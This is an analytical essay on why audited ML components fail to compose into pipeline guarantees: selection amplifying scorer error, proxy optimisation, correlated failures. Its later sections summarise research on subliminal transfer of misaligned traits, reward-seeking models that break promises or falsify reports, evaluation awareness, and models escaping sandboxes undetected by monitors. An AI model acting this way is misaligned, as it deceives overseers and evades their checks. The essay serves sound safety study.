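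A monitor usually cannot see the cart's true position, but in this example the reports are enough. The first "left" sends the cart from the center to the right edge, and another "left" before any "right" would send it off the path, so the monitor can block that second "left". If wind could also push the cart, the monitor could no longer infer its position from the reports, and a cautious monitor would have to block many harmless reports.

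Here a program derives the assumption, which is a good answer to the complaint that a contract can exclude only what its writers have thought of. But people have to supply the model of the cart, the safety property and the list of signals from which the program derives it. If the model leaves out that the floor may be wet, the assumption will too.

The method also helps less when the system's behavior depends mostly on the learned component. In the refund service, suppose the safety property is that the chosen draft is never more than 0.10 worse than the best one. Since the selector sends the scorer's top-rated draft, the weakest assumption about the scorer that guarantees this property is that its top-rated draft meets the same limit, which only restates the property.

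*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes three approaches to the wider problem. Some researchers verify the network and model the sensor, either mathematically or with a second learned model. Others write contracts for the learned parts. A third group replaces the network with a probabilistic abstraction, which for the cart would be a table of how often each report occurs at each position. The table makes the calculation manageable, but its figures come from test images, so the result depends on whether the images in use resemble the test images.

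### Why a single input cannot show resemblance

A complete record of one run is enough to decide whether that run satisfies a contract's assumption. It is not enough to decide whether inputs resemble an audit sample, because resemblance depends on how often different inputs occur, which can't be determined from a single input.

Suppose questions about gifts made up 2% of the questions in the scorer's audit, and the scorer rates answers to them inaccurately. After Christmas they make up 10%. A single gift question shouldn't trigger an alarm, since the audit contained such questions too, but a monitor can detect the change by counting gift questions in batches of 100. If it raises an alarm at seven or more, it will do so in about 0.4% of batches with the old mix and about 88% of batches with the new one.

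The service has answered up to 100 customers by the time the alarm sounds. Somebody must also have decided to count gift questions rather than questions about broken lamps. A monitor can immediately reject a single input that clearly lies outside the audit sample, such as a question in French when the audit used only English. But it cannot detect a change in the proportions of questions from one ordinary question, regardless of whether the change comes from the season or from a component that optimizes against the scorer.

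### A trait that passes through the filter

In the examples so far, a careful engineer could at least have named the property to check. That is harder in a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it now preferred owls, although its training data never mentioned an animal. They called this subliminal learning.

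*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study's filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and the traits that passed to students included misaligned behavior. In those experiments, the teacher and student had to be made from the same base model or from base models that behaved alike.

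*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trait's transfer to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student learning to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the trait passes much more easily between copies of one model.

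The filter in this pipeline meets its specification. An auditor could inspect all 10,000 examples and find only numbers, so the filter's error is zero on both the audit and working distributions. The failure is in the specification gap, because data that contains no reference to owls can still make this student prefer owls. The same file of numbers may change one student and be harmless to another. The failure therefore depends on the relation between the teacher and the student, which an audit of the filter does not measure.

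Better filters don't seem to solve the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a language model as a second filter on data that had already passed a keyword filter. The second filter caught all five destructive examples planted to test it, but removed only one of the 1,200 training examples. Transfer of the unsafe trait averaged 41.8% with the second filter and 35.5% without it. The increase may be noise, since one student model's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after only that one example was removed.

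*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A teacher model's preference for dolphins raised the student's by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted that preference. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

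### Does a different base model solve it?

The early results suggested that a contract could simply require the teacher and the student not to share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this rule on small models whose training history they could control. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model and counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than any control did.

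| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

These figures come from Pythia, a family of research models. Using a different base greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it. When Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, instead of on the numbers it generated, pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage. A rule requiring different bases would have been sensible in 2025, but it later turned out to be incomplete.

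A scorer can also pass on a trait, even though it sends the student only ratings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write lists of invented words or numbers, and rewarded them using scores from a model that had been made to favor one animal. The student's preference moved toward that animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The effects were small, and a typical example in the paper changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. But the trait also accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the scorers' total effect, so an auditor comparing two such scorers' ratings would see mostly agreement.

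*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased evaluator can change a student even when it only marks which of two answers is better. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the scorer came from a different model family.

Testing the finished student is a safeguard only if the test looks for the right trait under the right conditions. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference through three chains of ten models, each model trained only on numbers from the one before. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the tenth students never mentioned owls, although a measurement of their internal activity still showed the trait. The three chains are not a random sample, because the researchers had chosen two of the teachers for producing plenty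 of usable data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student may pick up a related trait instead, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss the effect.

Sceptics can also cite the sensitivity to instructions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it after training the whole of a much smaller model. The two studies used different models and training settings, so it is unclear how common the effect is in commercial pipelines. It can still happen while the filter works perfectly, which is enough for the argument about assumptions.

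### Checking the data and the student together

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that subliminal learning can sometimes be detected before training, which makes it a weaker objection to contracts than it would otherwise be. The method searches for the instruction that would make the base model most likely to produce the suspicious data. It first finds a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then prompts the model to put that instruction into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. On number sequences from teacher models instructed to love an animal, the method named the animal in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for the best existing method.

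This audit can detect a relation that no inspection of the numbers would reveal, because it runs the data through a model related to the student. It was less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector instead of an instruction. It also found traits in data that had not changed the student, so a positive result doesn't prove that training would do harm. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes another method, which aims to discover and prevent the transfer of a trait that nobody has specified.

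Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a reason not to rely on any single test. In a small network, Madl could predict transfer almost perfectly before training by checking whether the student's first update pointed in the direction that the teacher had moved. The same check did not work for language models that inherited a preference for a particular word, though a scan of the finished student could reveal the preference. None of the four audits Madl tried detected sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, although the student acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect. An engineer would have to know how a trait is transmitted before choosing a test, and would not know this for an unknown trait.

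### What would change each side's mind

For ordinary software, a good test would be fairly easy to set up. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study, but they designed the tools after finding the bugs. Someone could run the tools on a verified system that nobody has examined in this way, and compare the results with another eight months of expert review. If the tools found nearly everything, system-safety critics would have reason to accept that dangerous assumptions mostly belong to a few known types. If the reviewers kept finding new types, supporters of contracts would have to give up the idea that engineers can list every dangerous assumption before launch.

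For learned components, the most informative result would be a correct prediction about two models that nobody had tested together. Tang and colleagues studied how preferences transfer from teacher to student between different stages of one model's training. They found that the strength of transfer was roughly the product of how well the teacher passed on a preference and how readily the student acquired it, with a correction for how close the two stages were. This formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs held back from the calculation.

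If engineers could measure these two numbers separately for models from different vendors and use them to predict transfer between the models, two component audits would be enough to measure an interaction. That would seriously challenge the view that component audits miss interactions. Kim and Choi's results suggest that such predictions will be difficult. Scorers from the other model family did express the trait in their ratings, but they favored different texts from the ones that would have changed the student, so one number per model may not be enough. If the predictions fail and audits before training keep missing traits like sycophancy, supporters of contracts would have to concede that some assumptions can be checked only by training the student and testing the result.

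## What selection does to an audited error

An auditor usually reports a component's error as an average over ordinary inputs, but the next component selects by the ratings. For component guarantees to compose, a small audited error should keep the selection term of the error identity small. Even with a complete list of assumptions, whether it does depends on what the auditor measured and how hard the next component selects.

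### A scorer that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose one draft in a hundred is worth 0 but gets a perfect rating of 1 from the refund service's scorer. These drafts might promise an instant refund that does not exist. The scorer rates every other draft correctly, and always below 1. Suppose also that the raters' marks equal each draft's true worth, which keeps the specification gap out of the example. The scorer's average error is then 0.01.

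The selector sends the highest-rated of n drafts. Since only bad drafts get a rating of 1, it sends a bad draft whenever the n drafts include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last two columns of the table also assume that the worth of the other drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Drafts per question | Bad answers sent | Average rating of answers sent | Average worth of answers sent |
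| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.996 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1.000 | under 0.001 |

The average worth peaks at nine or ten drafts. From 69 drafts on, customers would do better with a single draft chosen at random. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall. The audit gives 0.01 in every row, and on ordinary drafts the scorer's ratings correlate at 0.94 with true worth, which would satisfy most auditors.

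### How much selection can add

Best-of-n selection has a simple limit. The selector can send a bad draft only if the generator wrote one, and the chance that at least one of n drafts is bad is at most n times the chance that a single draft is. The same holds for any other group of drafts, so no group can be more than n times as common among the answers sent as among ordinary drafts. It follows that best-of-n selection raises the average absolute error at most n-fold:

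E_P|M − T| ≤ n × E_Q|M − T|

For ten drafts the limit is 0.10, and the actual error is 0.096. For a hundred drafts the actual error is 0.634, but the limit is 1.00, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 when ratings lie between 0 and 1. The limit holds however the selector chooses, even if it is designed to find the scorer's mistakes.

The auditor has to report the average absolute error, though. For the earlier scorer whose overratings and underratings nearly canceled, this is 0.29 instead of 0.01, so the n-fold limit is above 1 even with four drafts.

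A second limit uses the standard deviation of the error. Let w be the number of times more common a draft is among the answers sent than in the audit. The shift in average error is then the average, over the audit distribution, of w − 1 times the draft's error minus the mean error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that such an average cannot exceed the product of the two quantities' typical sizes:

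E_P[M − T] − E_Q[M − T] ≤ sd_Q(M − T) × √χ²(P‖Q)

Here χ²(P‖Q), the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (w − 1)² over the audit distribution. It is 0 if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n, consider a draft whose rating is higher than that of a share F of all drafts. It wins only if the other n − 1 drafts all have lower ratings, so w = nFⁿ⁻¹. Averaging w² over all values of F from 0 to 1 gives n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

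χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

Ties between ratings can only reduce this figure. In the example, the error is 1 for one draft in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is about 0.0995.

| Drafts per question | Actual average error | n-fold limit | Cauchy-Schwarz limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.215 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.00 | 0.708 |

The n-fold limit is tighter for fewer than 50 drafts, and the Cauchy-Schwarz limit is tighter for more. With many drafts, the square root of χ² is close to √(n/2), so doubling the possible shift requires four times as many drafts.

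These limits quantify the earlier idea of a contract that covers only ten drafts from a named generator. If the supplier guarantees an average absolute error of at most 0.01 on that generator's drafts, the average error on the answers sent is at most 0.10. This is a full component guarantee, but its bound is ten times the figure in the audit report.

Such a guarantee also requires many labels. Suppose the retailer chooses among 100 drafts and wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of its answers are bad. If it relies on the n-fold limit, it has to show that at most one draft in 10,000 is bad. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 labeled drafts with none bad. If it instead labels the answers it sends, about 300 with none bad are enough.

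### Two selectors in a row

The retailer might add a second scorer, a slower and more expensive model that scores only finalists. The generator writes ten drafts, the first scorer picks the best, and the service repeats this ten times. The second scorer then picks the best of the ten finalists. Each stage can make a group of drafts at most ten times as common, so together they can make it at most 100 times as common. In general, two stages that select from n₁ and n₂ items have a combined limit of n₁ × n₂. With three stages of ten, the limit is 1,000, even though no selector compares more than ten items.

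If an auditor tests the second scorer on ordinary drafts and finds an average absolute error of 0.01, the limit on the error in the final answers is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the audit guarantees nothing. An audit in place, which tests the second scorer on the finalists it receives, removes the factor n₁. If the error there is also 0.01, the limit is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

The audit in place may instead find a much larger error. If both scorers overrate the same drafts, 9.6% of the finalists are bad, so the audit finds an error of 0.096 instead of 0.01. After the second stage, 63.4% of the answers are bad, the same share as with a single selection from 100 drafts. The error measured in place includes the effect of the first stage, although measuring it does not improve the second scorer. The retailer therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the first stage changes. The same applies to a ranker that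 receives its candidates from another model, as in many recommendation systems.

### Limits that hold on every draft

Selection changes how often each draft appears but not the scorer's error on any particular draft, so the earlier guarantee of an answer within 2δ of the best still holds. In this example, though, the scorer rates some worthless drafts at 1, so δ is 1 and the guarantee is only that the answer is within 2 of the best.

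Engineers may be able to establish an intermediate bound. Suppose a scorer's error is at most 0.05 on all but one draft in 10,000, and never more than 1. With ten drafts to choose from, the average error on the answers sent is at most 0.05 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.051. With a thousand, it is at most 0.15. Rare exceptions therefore do little harm until there are nearly enough drafts to expect one exception among them, which in this example is 10,000.

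Researchers have tried to define a good metric as one whose error stays within a fixed limit in every situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) rejected that definition in *Correlated Proxies* because, in many realistic cases, the metric was wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. If they are right, such a limit, which selection cannot weaken, is usually unavailable for learned scorers and for many hand-written ones. They looked for a weaker condition that still limits the damage.

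### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues study reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Developers usually cannot write down the true reward, so they train the program on a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people choose a proxy with some ordinary pattern of behavior in mind, which they call the base policy. For example, a planner who wants to shorten commutes might choose average speed as the proxy, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with less travel time.

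By their definition, a proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to a highway. This raised the average speed because traffic on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps could not move. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the original correlation contained no information about the effect of doing so.

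The definition suits an auditor because it requires the proxy to be good only on the audit distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward after optimization:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. χ² measures how far the new behavior has moved from the base. The formula comes from the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as before. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has variance 1 − r² and can add at most the square-root term to the proxy gain. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

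For the scorer with a correlation of 0.94, the theorem guarantees that the highest-scoring of ten drafts has an average worth of at least 0.72, and the actual average is 0.82. For the highest-scoring of a hundred, it guarantees only 0.29. A random draft averages 0.495, so the theorem correctly gives no assurance that selection helps in this case.

The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything the base policy would never do. Best-of-n always meets this condition because a selector can only send drafts that the generator writes. If engineers instead train the generator on the ratings, it may start to write drafts that it never wrote before, in which case χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Even without new kinds of draft, training can do more damage than selection. In the example, a generator that learned to write only the overrated drafts would make them 100 times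 as common, and every answer would be worthless.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy during training. The penalty is √χ² multiplied by √(1 − r²) and by the proxy's standard deviation, so it is stronger when the proxy is less reliable. Developers who tune language models usually penalize the KL divergence instead, which is the average logarithm of w over the new behavior. The KL divergence grows much more slowly than χ² when a few outputs become far more common. Choosing the best of a hundred drafts gives a KL divergence of about 3.6 from ordinary drafts, but a χ² of about 49.

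They also measure changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just in the actions it chooses at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee a minimum true reward. A pipeline's owner who checks that each step has changed only slightly therefore can't rule out a large change in the final result.

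They tested the penalty in five settings. The table gives the median true reward. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
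| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and adding the penalty prevented it. But in the pandemic simulation, the penalized policy gained only about a tenth as much as one trained on the true reward. For the language model, the penalty had only a small advantage over the usual KL penalty, scoring 16.94 against 16.81, and the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model, which the researchers did not train on directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

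The results also used information that a developer would not have. For each method, the table gives the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, which a developer cannot measure. This is less of a problem with the χ² penalty, because its results were less sensitive to the choice of strength than those of the alternatives. However, the researchers needed another neural network to estimate χ², so the safeguard itself depends on a learned component.

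*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) develops the idea further. It trains the policy against the worst true reward that would still have a correlation of r with the proxy on the base policy's behavior. That reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations the base policy never reaches. This is a pessimistic but fair account of what a component audit does not rule out.

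The mathematics leads to a similar penalty, except that the square of the proxy gain (in standard deviations) is subtracted from χ², since some change in behavior is necessary to raise the proxy at all. In the refund example, this raises the limit for the best of ten drafts from 0.72 to 0.74. In experiments across five environments, policies from this method had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their results varied less as the correlation changed. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features also shows which features the worst case depends on. In both versions the developer still has to supply r, and overestimating it would make the guarantee too optimistic.

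Another option is to optimize less. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. In the refund example, the equivalent would be stopping at ten drafts, but an auditor who knew only that the average error was 0.01 could not have calculated that limit.

### Where the large errors fall

Two scorers whose ratings correlate equally well with true worth can behave very differently under strong selection, because the highest ratings depend on the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models a rating as a draft's true worth plus an error, and examines what happens as the selector accepts only higher and higher ratings. Most of its theorems assume that the error is independent of the true worth.

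If the drafts' worth and the rating errors are both normally distributed, ratings become less informative very slowly as the selector accepts a smaller share of drafts. When the standard deviation of the errors is a fifth of that of the worth, ratings remain useful until the selector accepts fewer than about one draft in 270,000.

With exponential errors, which have a thicker tail, raising the threshold eventually stops improving the average worth of the selected drafts. Suppose worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors average 0.1. The average worth is 0.90 among drafts rated above 1, and it is still 0.90 among those rated above 2 or above 20.

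If errors follow a power law, so that very large ones are rare but not vanishingly so, a stricter threshold lowers the average worth of the drafts that pass. Consider an example with the same spread of worth, in which errors are never below 0.05 and average 0.075, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. Drafts rated above 1.1 have an average worth of 0.92. The average drops to 0.67 for drafts rated above 2 and to 0.53 for those rated above 10, little better than the 0.50 of a random draft. A rating of 10 is almost entirely error, so nearly any draft could have received it.

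The paper derives a rule of thumb from the cases with thicker tails. When the correlation between rating and worth is 0.9, accepting less than roughly the top half of drafts may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and accepting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures indicate a risk but don't apply in every case. The same formula sets the limit for the refund scorer, whose correlation is 0.94, at the top 36%, yet taking the best of ten drafts improved the service considerably.

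In all these cases, selection can at worst bring the average back to that of a random draft, because when errors are independent of worth, a better draft is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one. The refund scorer did worse than chance because its large errors all fell on worthless drafts. The paper's last theorem shows that if errors have the thickest tail on the worst items, selection can make the outcome worse without limit, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of worth.

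A small simulation in the same paper gives a milder example. A recommendation algorithm influences what its user wants, and the metric for choosing the algorithm underestimates how addictive its recommendations are. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest score any version achieved on the goal was 56,539.

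*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts the outcomes by what happens to the goal. In the benign case, the correlation fades but the goal still rises toward its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law example above is weak, although the earlier paper calls it strong because the correlation turns negative. The refund scorer is strong because the worth of its answers approaches 0 as the number of drafts grows.

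The paper finds that when worth and error are normally distributed and worth varies more, dependence between them changes how quickly selection improves worth, but not whether it does. If worth has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.5, worth accounts for about 67% of a very high rating when the two are independent. If errors tend to be larger on better drafts, with a covariance of 0.25, the share is about 63%.

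They also construct a counterexample to the simple rule that thicker tails are more dangerous. In it, the largest errors mostly occur where the goal is lowest, and the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. When the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, their approximation gives an average goal of 0.01 for the heavier tail and 0.0001 for the lighter one. A single artificial distribution doesn't show how real scorers behave, but it does show that an auditor who measures only the overall distribution of errors may predict the wrong result.

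An auditor therefore needs to know how good the highest-rated drafts are, and finding out often takes little work. In the refund example, half of the drafts with the top 2% of ratings are bad and half are very good. An auditor who labeled 20 of these drafts would expect to find ten bad ones, but would most likely find none in a random sample of 20 from all the drafts. This is still an audit of one component, but the auditor has to know that the next component selects drafts with high ratings.

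### Components that learn what the grader wants

All these limits assume that the generator is a fixed source of drafts. A trained generator may learn what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

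To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more the copies' behavior differs, the more it depends on what the model expects the grader to reward. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test.

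They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

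Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. The researchers checked the method on a model that others had trained to cheat on its tests. That model shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These results come from unreleased versions and from beliefs that the researchers planted, so they don't show how often a finished product behaves this way.

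Reward-seeking makes a model's behavior in an audit an unreliable guide to its behavior in a pipeline. Suppose an auditor tests the late version in a setting that appears to reward honesty and finds that it breaks 9% of its promises. If the pipeline then rewards finished tasks, the model may break closer to 87% of its promises. No limit based on n or χ² covers that difference, because those limits assume selection among the audited answers, and here the model gives different answers when the apparent grader changes.

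A model may also behave differently because it notices the audit. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

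A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without one, the rate of bad behavior in the absence of awareness could fall anywhere in a wide range. If an auditor saw bad behavior in 3% of transcripts, and awareness might have suppressed it in another 43%, that rate could be as high as 46%. It could also be below 3%, if some models misbehave because they take the scenario for fiction.

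Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

An audit of a monitor can quickly go out of date when the model upstream improves. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandboxes succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try, and the developers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes requiring the most complicated steps.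 Even so, testing the monitor against the earlier models would have greatly underestimated how often Mythos 5.2 could get past it.

Auditing in place helps with models' awareness of being audited as well as with selection. If the retailer chooses 300 answers at random after the service has sent them, the generator and the scorer cannot have treated those answers differently from the rest. The models may still know that any answer could be checked later, and a reward-seeking model would then write every answer to please the raters. This is harmless as long as the raters can recognize a solved problem. Otherwise, the sample will look good for the same reason the ratings did, and the retailer has to find out what happened to the customers.

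## Whether component errors add, cancel or coincide

Suppose the retailer adds a second filter from another vendor and sends only drafts that both filters pass. Separate audits find that each filter misses 5% of forbidden drafts. The share of forbidden drafts that get past both could be anywhere from 0%, if the filters never miss the same draft, to 5%, if they always miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, it is 0.25%. Each filter's audit results would be the same in all three cases.

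When every component has to be right, an auditor can still set a safe upper limit on the pipeline's failure rate by adding the components' failure rates. When two filters back each other up, the only safe limit is the lower of their two failure rates, so the retailer can't guarantee that using both will work better than using the better one alone.

### Why separately built components fail together

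Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if their authors never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) set out the argument in *Modelling software design diversity*. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program written for the task will fail on it. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

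P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. Since a variance can't be negative, multiplying the two failure rates never overestimates the chance that both components fail. It usually underestimates it, and is exact only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of forbidden drafts break the policy indirectly, and each filter misses half of these but catches all the others. Each filter then misses 5% overall, as before, but the two together miss 0.10 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% that independent filters would miss. Any draft that one filter misses must break the policy indirectly, so the other filter has a 50% chance of missing it too. Each further filter only halves the share that gets through, whereas an independent one would divide it by 20.

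The formula gives an average over all the programs developers might have written. A particular pair may do much better or worse, so the formula can't replace measuring the filters the retailer has bought.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs that teams develop by different methods. If inputs have difficulty θ_A under one method and θ_B under the other, then

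P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one filter misses half the drafts with indirect wording, the other misses half the drafts with complicated sums, and each group makes up 10% of forbidden drafts. If no draft belongs to both groups, the filters never fail together. If 1% of drafts belong to both, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, the same as for independent filters. With a smaller overlap, the joint rate is lower than that.

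A negative covariance is the best case for diversity, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They add that choosing the most different method can backfire if it produces much less reliable programs. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between two components.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming was an attempt to benefit from such differences. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Its supporters generally assumed that versions written separately would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later developed STAMP.)

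Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all the versions on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

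Some of these failures came from the same mistake. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every shared fault the researchers examined involved versions from both.

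Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in Knight and Leveson's calculations of voting among three versions, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single version. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

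Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. But Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps prevent requirements errors, which every version would share.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made code much cheaper. A pipeline's owner can just as easily buy a second filter or scorer, but whether it helps depends on how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

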